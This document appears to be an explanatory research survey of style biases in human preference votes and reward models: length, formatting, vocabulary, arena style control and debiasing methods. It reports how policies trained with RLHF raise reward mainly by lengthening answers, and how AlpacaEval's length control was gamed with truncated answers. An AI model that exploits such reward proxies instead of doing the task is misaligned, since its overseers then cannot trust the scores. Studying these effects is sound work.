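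The main argument for discovering features is that it can find ones, such as sustainability, that few named lists would have included. Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles that explain the choices. Among each method's top ten features on each of five datasets, 43 of the 50 discovered features were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 proposed principles. The principles tended to be more general, and none captured Chatbot Arena voters' tendency to prefer unsafe answers to refusals.

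These weights describe correlations, as the researchers point out in a footnote. In the preprint, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), the table captions gave the number of features that "affect" preference, and the conference version changed the word to "predict". One experiment went beyond correlation by changing the labels. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request counted against an answer by 31 points, and the examples where this feature was strongest were mostly proper refusals of toxic requests. The researchers reversed the human choice in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Other scores stayed within the margin of error. The original reward model had therefore learned to penalize refusals at least partly from these labels.

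An average weight can also hide disagreement among annotators. In Community Alignment, which records who made each choice, prose in place of a list had an average weight of −0.37 per standard deviation of the feature. Individual annotators' weights had a standard deviation of 0.42 around this average, and an estimated 18% of annotators preferred prose. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't match both groups' preferences.

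Discovered features are hard to compare across datasets because each dataset gets its own autoencoder, so a feature from one has no exact counterpart in another. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues wrote down twelve features of general interest and had a language model label them in 10,000 pairs per dataset, which is essentially the named-feature method again. Flippant jokes helped answers on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and hurt them in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the twelve features. A developer who trains one reward model on a mixture of these datasets is therefore training it on contradictory style preferences, and human weights from one dataset are a poor standard for judging a reward model trained on another.

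## Length, formatting and vocabulary in public arena votes

A public arena is a website that collects votes on language models' answers. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which estimates one strength for each language model, and publish a ranking. Developers can also train reward models on the votes.

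Longer answers win far more often than shorter ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that in the company's own arena, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. In *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base model, then let visitors compare the models' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the two lengths were within a factor of 1.2 to 81% when they differed by a factor of more than 6.7. These figures are not adjusted for quality, so the longer answers may have won partly because they were better.

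### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, an adjustment to the ranking of Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS ran at the time. It adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry regression:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_{m(A)} - \beta_{m(B)} + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big).$$

Here β is the strength of the language model that wrote each answer, z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and γ is that feature's weight. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. Arena operators mainly need β, while auditors of reward models mainly need γ.

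LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two values, (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), before standardizing it. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens then differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens, also 20 tokens apart, differ by 0.33. The formula works less well for counts such as the number of bold words, because when one answer has none, the difference is 1 whether the other has one or forty.

LMSYS fitted the regression with length, formatting or both:

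| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With a length weight of 0.249, being one standard deviation longer raises an otherwise evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Having one standard deviation more list items raises it to less than 51%. Adding length to the regression cuts the formatting weights by about two-thirds in total, but adding formatting barely changes the length weight. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor.

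With controls for both length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational and that length may be correlated with aspects of quality it didn't measure. For example, writing out the reasoning for a hard question makes an answer both longer and better.

According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. The *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena, as the site is now called, records that the operators turned it off by default for search models in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026 they began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ongoing chats. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat,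 so the operators added a term for each bias to the regression.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added emoji counts and tone to the style features. A language model classified the tone of each chatbot's responses on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.043 for a negative one and −0.004 for emoji. Tone appeared to matter more in the raw win rates, which don't adjust for length or for which chatbot answered. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

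Style control adapts a method that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced for automatic judges. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The method fits a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate, which estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Before the adjustment, the baseline model's own win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be verbose. After the adjustment, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

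The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters like long answers too, so closer agreement with them doesn't establish that the adjusted scores measure correctness better.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the adjustment. They kept GPT-4's strong answers that were about as long as the baseline's and cut the rest to a few characters. The regression attributed the truncated answers' losses to their shortness, so the win rate rose from 3.7% without length control to 25.9% with it. A penalty on large length weights reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. This is an extreme case of confounding, because length predicted which answers would lose, but they were bad because they were incomplete.

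### Formatting in French votes

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 decisive votes from French-language conversations on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They measured only the text that users could see when they voted, because 11.2% of the conversations continued after the vote. Their formatting regression covers 137,113 votes on 116 language models and has one coefficient per model. They fitted each formatting feature first alone and then with the other four. The table gives the change in an answer's odds of winning when it leads the other answer by one standard deviation on a feature.

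| Feature | Fitted alone | Fitted together |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

For two evenly matched answers, the joint estimate for bold text corresponds to a win rate of 54%. The code-block estimate is not statistically significant. Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether features interact, for instance whether bold text matters more in an answer with headers. None of the ten pairwise interactions was significant after correction for multiple tests, so a simple sum of the features seems adequate.

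These numbers are not comparable with LMSYS's because the French study standardizes the raw difference in counts. By that measure, the difference between forty bold passages and none is much larger than the difference between one and none. This could be one reason bold text has a larger weight in the French votes, although the models and voters also differ.

### Why the weights shrink

Every weight in the table is smaller in the joint regression because the features tend to occur together (collinearity). For example, suppose the standardized differences in bold text and length have a correlation of 0.9, and voters' true weights are 0.10 for bold text and 0.15 for length. A regression with bold text alone returns about 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235, or +26% in win odds, because answers with more bold text are usually longer too. With both features included, the estimate for bold text is about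 0.10, or +11%.

This correction makes each weight less certain, since few votes involve an answer that is longer without also having more bold text. In a linear regression, collinearity multiplies the variance of feature k's estimated weight by the variance inflation factor,

$$\text{VIF}_k = \frac{1}{1 - R_k^2},$$

where R² is the share of the variation in feature k that the other features explain. With a correlation of 0.9 between two features, R² is 0.81 and the factor is 5.3. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it becomes 2.3 times as large. Logistic regression behaves in roughly the same way.

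Whether collinearity matters depends on the number of votes. Without it, the standard error of a standardized feature's weight is about 2/√n for evenly matched answers, which is 0.005 for 137,113 votes and 0.07 for 795. Multiplying by 2.3 to account for collinearity gives 0.012 and 0.16, so only the larger dataset can separate weights of 0.10 and 0.15.

Huang and colleagues had 795 usable votes in the first stage of their experiment and 1,096 in the second, after the agents had retrained their models. Between the stages, the weight on length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, while the weight on bold text fell from 0.22 to −0.01. The sum of all four style weights hardly changed, from 0.68 to 0.73. An answer one standard deviation ahead on every feature would have won about 66% of the time in the first stage and 67% in the second. Collinearity typically produces this pattern, because overestimating one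 feature's weight leads to underestimating the weights of features that occur with it, though tastes and prompts may also have differed between the stages.

The tone variables in sentiment control probably have the most extreme collinearity. Every answer has exactly one of the five tones, so if each tone enters the regression as a yes-or-no variable, the five differences between two answers always sum to zero. Each difference is then an exact linear combination of the other four, and regressing it on them gives an R² of 1 and an infinite variance inflation factor. The votes can determine how a cheerful answer does against a neutral one, but not a separate reward for each tone. The five published weights would then depend partly on a convention in the fitting software.

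### Adding length and vocabulary

Zilinskas and colleagues next added length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety to the regression, using the 127,092 votes that had all the measurements.

Vocabulary variety was measured in two ways. The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because common words keep recurring. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) is the average of this ratio over a sliding window of 50 tokens, which makes it nearly independent of length.

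| Feature | Change in win odds per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety (MATTR) | +16.8% |
| Bold text | +11.0% |
| Length | +8.3% |
| Headers | +6.8% |
| Emoji | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +2.4% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Share of long sentences | −3.6% |
| Type-token ratio (TTR) | −26.3% |

The formatting-only regression on the same votes gave +20.4% for bold text, and including length and language removes nearly half of that estimate.

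The length estimate of +8.3% probably understates how much voters reward length. Longer answers have a lower TTR, so the negative weight on TTR also favors them, and the length weight shrank substantially when the researchers added the language features. The regression also gives 100 extra tokens the same weight in short and long answers, but length mattered more among short ones. A one-standard-deviation lead in length raised the win odds by 44.6% among answers of below-median length and by 6.3% among longer answers.

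The MATTR association remains positive in several checks. It falls to +11.7% when the researchers exclude common function words and to +13.3% when they exclude capitalized words, which removes many names. Another measure of vocabulary variety gives +12.7%, but among shorter answers the association is only +4.5%. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling MATTR a measure of rich vocabulary because an answer that uses the specific terms of its subject also scores higher, and such an answer may simply be more informative.

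The opposite signs on MATTR and TTR also need careful interpretation. Both measure vocabulary variety, and a regression can give overlapping measures large weights that partly cancel. Refitting the regression without TTR would show how much the MATTR estimate depends on having both in the model.

Readability adds little. Two of the three readability formulas are not significant, and the researchers do not interpret the third (+3.4%) separately because it overlaps too much with the others. These formulas measure only part of fluency, and two of them were designed for English. Presentation as a whole also improves the prediction of individual votes only slightly. The regression with formatting and model coefficients classifies 63.5% of votes correctly, and the full regression 64.2%.

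Some weights depend on how many prompts the user sent before voting. The association for bold text was +15.8% after a single prompt and +3.1% after several, while the association for vocabulary diversity (MATTR) changed only from +16.2% to +13.7%. Readers may rely less on visual cues once they have seen more of each model. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may also differ in their questions or in the quality of the first answers. About 89% of the votes came after a single prompt, so a reward model trained on all the votes would mostly learn the preferences users show after one prompt.

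In an exploratory analysis that classified requests by keyword, code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% for coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing requests. These opposite preferences may explain why code blocks have almost no weight in the pooled formatting regression.

### What model coefficients remove and what they leave

Suppose one language model gives more accurate answers than the others and also writes longer ones. In a regression without a coefficient for each model, its wins increase the weight on length. If the regression includes these coefficients, the model's own coefficient accounts for its average advantage, and the weight on length depends on whether models do better than usual when their answers are longer than usual for that matchup.

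This control makes a large difference in the French data:

| Feature | Without model coefficients | With model coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Vocabulary variety (MATTR) | +32.3% | +16.8% |
| Mean sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |

On the log-odds scale, stable differences between models account for 59% of the original bold-text weight, 45% of the MATTR weight and 89% of the sentence-length weight. Preferred models evidently tend to write longer sentences, but when the same two models are compared, sentence length barely predicts the vote. An auditor whose pairs come from several language models should include model coefficients in both the human and the reward-gap regressions. Otherwise, a reward model that favors responses from better models can appear to favor the style in which those models write.

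A model's coefficient doesn't capture differences in quality among its own answers. For example, a model might usually give a complete 400-token answer but refuse one request in ten in 40 tokens, and lose whenever it refuses. Its coefficient reflects its average performance over both kinds of answer. Because the refusals are short and do worse than that average, the regression increases the weight on length even if voters care only about getting an answer. The same happens when a model makes a mistake and stops early, or only sometimes includes a useful example. Zilinskas and colleagues list correctness and refusals among the differences their controls don't remove.

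The regression for Scale AI's arena includes model coefficients, length, formatting and loading time, and slower answers were more likely to win. Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer, but acknowledges that unobserved confounders could also explain the result. For instance, a model that sometimes reasons for longer before replying may give better answers when it does. Loading time would then predict wins even if no voter noticed it, and a weight on length could arise in the same way.

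Giving each answer its own quality term would account for differences in quality, but the comparisons alone could then no longer determine the weight on length. An independent measure of quality, such as a fact check, can account for some of these differences without such terms.

### Whether adjusted rankings measure capability better

Full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models in the French ranking by at least ten places. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard has its own version of style control, and turning it on in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st. A prior belief that GPT-5.3 is one of the best models is not independent evidence that such a change corrects the ranking.

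Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation was 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 with the formatting-adjusted ranking and 0.635 with the fully adjusted one. The formatting-adjusted ranking had a lower correlation than the raw ranking on all seven benchmarks, and the fully adjusted ranking had a lower one on six. The exception covered only ten models. The comparisons provide no evidence that the adjustments improved the rankings. They also don't show that the adjustments made the rankings worse, because all the confidence intervals for the changes in correlation included zero.

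These results leave open whether style control removes bias or useful information. The adjustment should bring a ranking closer to capability if voters choose formatted answers for their appearance, but it removes a sign of quality if stronger models organize their answers better. Both could be true, and the benchmarks cover too few models to show how much each matters. A clear layout may also help readers in ways that these benchmarks, which test skills such as mathematics and coding, don't measure.

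A model's rating can rise along with the length of its answers even after controlling for length, as a case from *RSI Arena* shows. In the first stage, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a median answer of 61 tokens and a style-adjusted rating 207 points below that of a reference model. After retraining, its median answer was 508 tokens and the gap was 35 points. Much of this gain may reflect better content, since many of the original answers were probably too short to be useful. Some of it could also arise because the control models the relationship between length and votes incorrectly, and it isn't possible to tell from the ratings how much each contributed.

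Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side and stating that what the adjustment removes is a choice. They also propose that arenas randomly vary the formatting of answers while keeping the content the same. The difference in votes would then measure the effect of formatting without using model coefficients as a proxy for quality.

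## Length in reward models trained on human and synthetic preferences

People who vote in public arenas tend to choose longer answers, and a reward model trained on such choices can learn to reward length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *A Long Way to Go* and found that reward models were the main reason RLHF makes answers longer. Earlier researchers had noticed the increase in length but had largely dismissed it as a side effect of the training algorithm.

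They trained one reward model on each of three datasets, starting each time from Llama-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, with human judgments of which is better.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of synthetic preferences in conversations. A language model writes both answers, one of them after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". That answer counts as the rejected one, so nobody has to compare the two.

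| Dataset | Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The researchers generated eight answers to each prompt, correlated length with reward among the eight, and averaged the correlations over prompts. Questions that call for long answers therefore can't produce the correlation by themselves.

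The labels favor longer answers only slightly, but the scores follow length closely. These results don't establish that the model amplified the labels' preference for length, because a correlation doesn't measure how much each extra token adds to the score. A reward model that had learned only a tiny reward for length would still have a correlation of 1. WebGPT's preferences are hard to predict, so the model may have learned little besides a modest length weight, which could then dominate the scores. The correlations also reflect other features of long answers, such as more detail.

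### Splitting the reward gain by length

The researchers then trained a language model against each reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Rewards rose too. To find out how much they rose among answers of similar length, Singhal and colleagues used length stratification:

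1. Sort the answers written before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide.
2. In each band, subtract the mean reward of the "before" answers from that of the "after" answers.
3. Average these differences, weighting each band by the number of answers in it.
4. Divide the result by the overall rise in mean reward.

In symbols, with n_b answers in band b and N in total,

$$\text{within-band share} = \frac{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)}{\bar r^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r^{\,\text{before}}}.$$

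In an invented example with two length bands, 80 of 100 answers are short before training, with a mean reward of 0, and 20 are long, with a mean reward of 1. The overall mean is 0.2. After training, 20 answers are short and average 0.1, while 80 are long and average 1.1, for an overall mean of 0.9. The overall mean rises by 0.7, but the mean within each band rises by only 0.1, so the within-band share is 14%. The other 0.6 comes from moving 60 answers from the short band to the long one.

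| Dataset | Total gain in reward | Gain within length bands | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is fragile because training more than doubled the average length, which left few length bands with both kinds of answer. The researchers repeated the experiment with three times the usual penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which kept the trained model closer to its starting point. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the 256-token maximum before training, so the model had little room to increase its reward by writing more.

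Stratifying by length separates gains made at the same length from gains made by writing more, but it can't distinguish useful additions from padding. If training taught a model to add a relevant 40-token example to every answer, the improvement would count as a shift between length bands. The 2% is therefore evidence that higher rewards depended on longer answers, but it doesn't establish whether the added text was useful.

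### A reward for length alone

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that uses only the number of tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

An answer of the target length L gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models prompted to act as human annotators compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset.

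| Dataset | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward | Win rate of the longest of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the learned and length-only rewards performed about equally well. A good win rate after RLHF is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has learned to recognize quality.

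The researchers acknowledge that the simulated annotators may simply have preferred longer answers. The control in the last column is evidence that this is not the full explanation. For this control, the starting model wrote eight answers and the researchers kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length evidently changed other features of the answers too.

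Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. The starting model would seldom write repetitive padding, so padding incurs a large penalty, and a more descriptive answer can reach the target with a smaller one. Without the penalty, the length-only reward produced longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. A reward based only on length can therefore be useful for training if something else discourages padding.

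### Why reward models pick up length

The researchers tried to limit length during reinforcement learning with a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, rescaled rewards and the removal of very long answers. Some of these runs failed to raise the reward, and answers still became longer in every run that did raise it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets.

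They next changed the reward models' training data, starting with length balancing. They sorted pairs into 10-token bins by difference in length, then discarded pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. For example, if pairs whose preferred answer was 20 tokens longer outnumbered those whose preferred answer was 20 tokens shorter, they removed the surplus.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
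|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing the training data by length was likely to reduce accuracy somewhat. The test pairs still favored longer answers, so a model that ignored length got fewer of them right. Balancing also shrinks the training set, by at least a quarter on RLCD, where the longer answer won 63.1% of the time. But on WebGPT the balanced model did barely better than guessing, which suggests that the original had learned little besides length. The balanced Stack model was still usefully accurate without relying on length.

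Balancing the RLCD data by length barely changed the correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is hard to remove. It could also mean that the model rewards a feature that accompanies length, such as detail. After balancing, length no longer helps predict the training labels, but the more detailed answers a language model writes will still tend to be longer, so a reward model that favors detail would still produce scores that correlate with length.

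To see how the preference for length develops, the researchers trained reward models for five passes through the data, recorded the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair, and averaged each pair's gap over the last four passes. Most averages stayed near zero, so the models never became confident about most pairs. The researchers then grouped the pairs by average gap and checked how often the longer answer was the preferred one. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs that a model got confidently right and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong, so the models' confident predictions usually favored the longer answer whether or not they were correct.

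Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to learn from most pairs and may rely too heavily on a small number of easy ones, which length predicts. Models trained without the easy pairs, on roughly the least confident half of the data, still had correlations between length and reward of 0.67 on WebGPT, 0.31 on Stack and 0.57 on RLCD.

Adding pairs with mismatched answers worked better. In these pairs, the rejected answer to a question is labeled as better than a preferred answer to a different question. A model can rank them correctly by checking which answer addresses the question, but length helps little. Correlations with length fell to 0.35, 0.37 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on each. This is some evidence that much of the original correlation with length was unnecessary for predicting the preferences.

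The direction of the effect depends on the labels. The scores of a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness preferences had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and training a language model to maximize those scores didn't make its answers longer. Refusing to answer is often harmless, and refusals are short.

### When longer answers deserve a higher score

Singhal and colleagues allow that optimizing for length can be legitimate, since a longer answer may contain more information. Two of their sample outputs show why a single length weight is hard to interpret, because both answers became much longer after training but only the first clearly improved. Asked in a multiple-choice question which mixture a magnet would separate, the model first answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After training, it correctly chose iron and aluminum nails and discussed the alternatives at length.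 Asked why adults don't fall out of bed, the model initially gave a one-sentence explanation. After training, it wrote seven sentences, which included a digression on medical conditions and ended by attributing the matter mostly to "choice and comfort".

Rewarding length can also be a mistake on one dataset but not on another. On Stack, the balanced reward model produced answers that averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the standard one, and the simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. The researchers suspect that these annotators may favor length, in which case the result understates the improvement. On RLCD, balancing shortened answers from 94 tokens to 82, and the shorter answers won only 44% of comparisons with the standard ones. The standard Stack reward apparently encouraged unnecessary words, whereas the shorter RLCD answers seem to have lost something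 useful.

### Replacing the straight line with a curve

In the French arena votes, length mattered more among short answers than among long ones, which a single length weight can't capture. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use a more flexible estimate. They treat each score as the sum of an underlying reward and a contribution that depends only on length, and estimate that contribution by local regression:

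1. For an answer of a given length, find the third of all scored answers that are closest to it in length.
2. Give each of these a weight of (1 − u³)³, where u is its distance in length divided by the distance of the farthest one. An answer halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and one nine-tenths of the way gets 0.02.
3. Fit a weighted straight line to their rewards, and take its value at the chosen length.
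4. Repeat this for every answer. Then refit several times with less weight on answers far from the fitted values, so that a few unusual scores don't bend the curve.

Each line covers only a limited range of lengths, so together the lines can form a curve. Suppose the fitted reward is −1.0 at 200 characters, 0.5 at 700, and 0.8 at both 2,000 and 2,500. Going from 200 to 700 characters then raises the fitted reward by 1.5 points, while going from 2,000 to 2,500 doesn't change it. To correct the reward gap between two answers, the method subtracts the difference between their fitted values.

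Huang and colleagues applied a version with wider neighborhoods to 33 reward models on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, which was almost guaranteed because they had fitted the curve to the same scores. Accuracy rose by an average of nearly 3 points, but always choosing the shorter answer gets 60% of RewardBench pairs right, so a method that lowers the scores of long answers has an advantage there. Average accuracy was highest when they subtracted 1.4 times the estimated contribution of length, which mildly penalizes long answers.

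The curve describes how reward varies with length. Treating all of that variation as bias assumes that the underlying reward doesn't vary with length on average across the dataset. The RewardBench labels violate this assumption because shorter answers are more often correct. The assumption would also fail in a dataset where longer answers are more often correct, and the correction would then remove reward that reflected their correctness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for particular sets of prompts, such as requests to be concise, and let the user adjust the strength of the correction.

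Because the method fits its curve to answers to all prompts together, differences between prompts can also affect the curve. If a reward model scores answers to coding questions highly and those answers tend to be long, the curve will rise even if length doesn't affect the scores of answers to the same question. An auditor can avoid this by including several functions of length in the pairwise-choice decomposition, where properties of the prompt cancel.

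### Measurements from 2026

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) examined five surface features on most of RewardBench: length, the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt. They tested GRM and FsfairX, two small reward models from 2024, and INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model that led RewardBench in December 2025. The table gives each model's accuracy when the better answer had more of a feature, then when it had less.

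| Feature | GRM (2B) | FsfairX (7B) | INF-ORM (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89.9% / 89.3% | 95.1% / 77.9% | 96.7% / 95.7% |
| Paragraph breaks | 92.8% / 90.7% | 93.2% / 75.6% | 97.8% / 93.9% |
| Overlap with prompt | 92.2% / 89.9% | 79.5% / 82.5% | 97.4% / 95.7% |
| Exclamation marks | 94.3% / 85.6% | 90.8% / 71.1% | 97.9% / 90.7% |
| Bold text | 94.0% / 100% | 94.0% / 66.7% | 98.0% / 66.7% |

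The benchmark's labels don't depend on the reward model, so these figures measure errors as well as dependence on each feature. FsfairX chose the wrong answer in 22% of pairs where the better answer was shorter and in 5% of pairs where it was longer. INF-ORM's two error rates differed by only 1 percentage point. The two groups contain different questions, though, so differences in difficulty may affect the comparison. The features also overlap (long answers have more paragraphs, for example), so the rows don't measure separate effects. The second bold-text figures could be based on as few as three pairs.

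The researchers also had the models score five answers to each of 60,000 prompts and compared the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Where the two differed in length, the highest-scoring answer was longer in 63% of pairs for FsfairX, 55% for GRM and 51% for INF-ORM. Where they differed in bold text, the highest-scoring answer had more of it in 65% to 67% of pairs for all three models. INF-ORM therefore had almost no overall preference for longer answers but still favored answers with more bold text. The comparison has no independent measure of quality, so those answers may have been better.

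In the two small models, Shinoda and colleagues then found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature and fixed that activity at its median value. They edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and under 0.1% in FsfairX. FsfairX's length figures barely changed, from 95.1% and 77.9% to 95.3% and 78.0%. GRM scored the longer answer highest in 52% of pairs, down from 55%. A neuron's activity can correlate with length without having much influence on the score, so these small effects don't rule out a strong length preference carried by other neurons. Local regression narrowed FsfairX's accuracy difference to 7.5 points, but the model then scored the longer answer highest in only 42% of pairs, which suggests that correcting for length can create a bias toward shorter answers.

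*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on a sample of 1,000 arena votes in which people preferred the shorter, plainer answer. The votes come from English, single-turn, non-coding conversations with a clear winner. In each pair, the rejected answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and has at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the voters 20%, 23%, 34%, 36% and 51% of the time, or 33% on average.

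The researchers used the votes to select the pairs, so these figures are not error rates for arena pairs in general. Suppose that the longer answer is better in 90% of such comparisons and that each voter picks the better answer 80% of the time. The shorter answer then gets 26% of the votes, but it is better in only 31% of the pairs where it wins. A perfect judge of quality would therefore score 31% on a test set built this way. The low scores do show that most of these models usually side with the longer, more formatted answer. To find out how often that is wrong, an auditor would need pairs in which the longer answer won, as well as either repeated votes on each pair or a separate check of quality.

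Liu and colleagues also reduce this dependence by editing only the reward model's final linear layer. Their method finds a direction in the model's internal representation of answers that varies with a feature such as length, and makes the score depend less on that direction. Combining up to four such edits raised average agreement with the voters from 33% to 51%. They only used edits that lowered accuracy on a held-out set of ordinary preference pairs by no more than 2 points. Much of the models' preference for longer, more formatted answers was therefore unnecessary for predicting the preferences in those pairs, as in the earlier experiment with mismatched answers.

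Better evidence of a mistake comes from training language models against the original and edited versions of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the results from 1 to 10.

| Language model | Stage | Mean words | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 274 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original reward | 331 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited reward | 285 | 4.53 |
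| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 301 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original reward | 318 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited reward | 291 | 4.01 |

With the original reward, Qwen3-4B wrote 57 more words per answer and gained almost nothing in judged quality. With the edited reward, both models wrote shorter answers of equal or higher quality. However, the ratings come from a single language model. The edits can also affect formatting, confidence and other features, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding length.

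## Fluency: grammar, readability and familiar phrasing

An auditor can measure length by counting tokens, but fluency has no single measure. A text can be grammatical but hard to follow, or the reverse. An audit therefore has to use a proxy, and the choice of proxy affects the weight that the regression returns. Three common proxies are the number of grammatical errors, the score from a readability formula, and the text's probability under a language model.

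### Three ways to measure fluency

A grammar checker or a human reader can count errors, usually per 100 words so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. The count is easy to interpret, but a misplaced comma counts as much as a garbled clause unless the auditor weights errors by severity. Checkers also flag sentence fragments in lists and dialect forms that readers may not mind, and they miss sentences that are grammatical but convoluted. Modern language models make few grammatical errors, so the feature's weight is hard to estimate precisely. If the two answers differ in grammatical errors in only 2% of 10,000 pairs, the weight depends on just 200 pairs. With the difference coded as +1 or −1, the standard error is about 0.14, which is large compared with the weights of up to 0.24 found in the helpfulness data.

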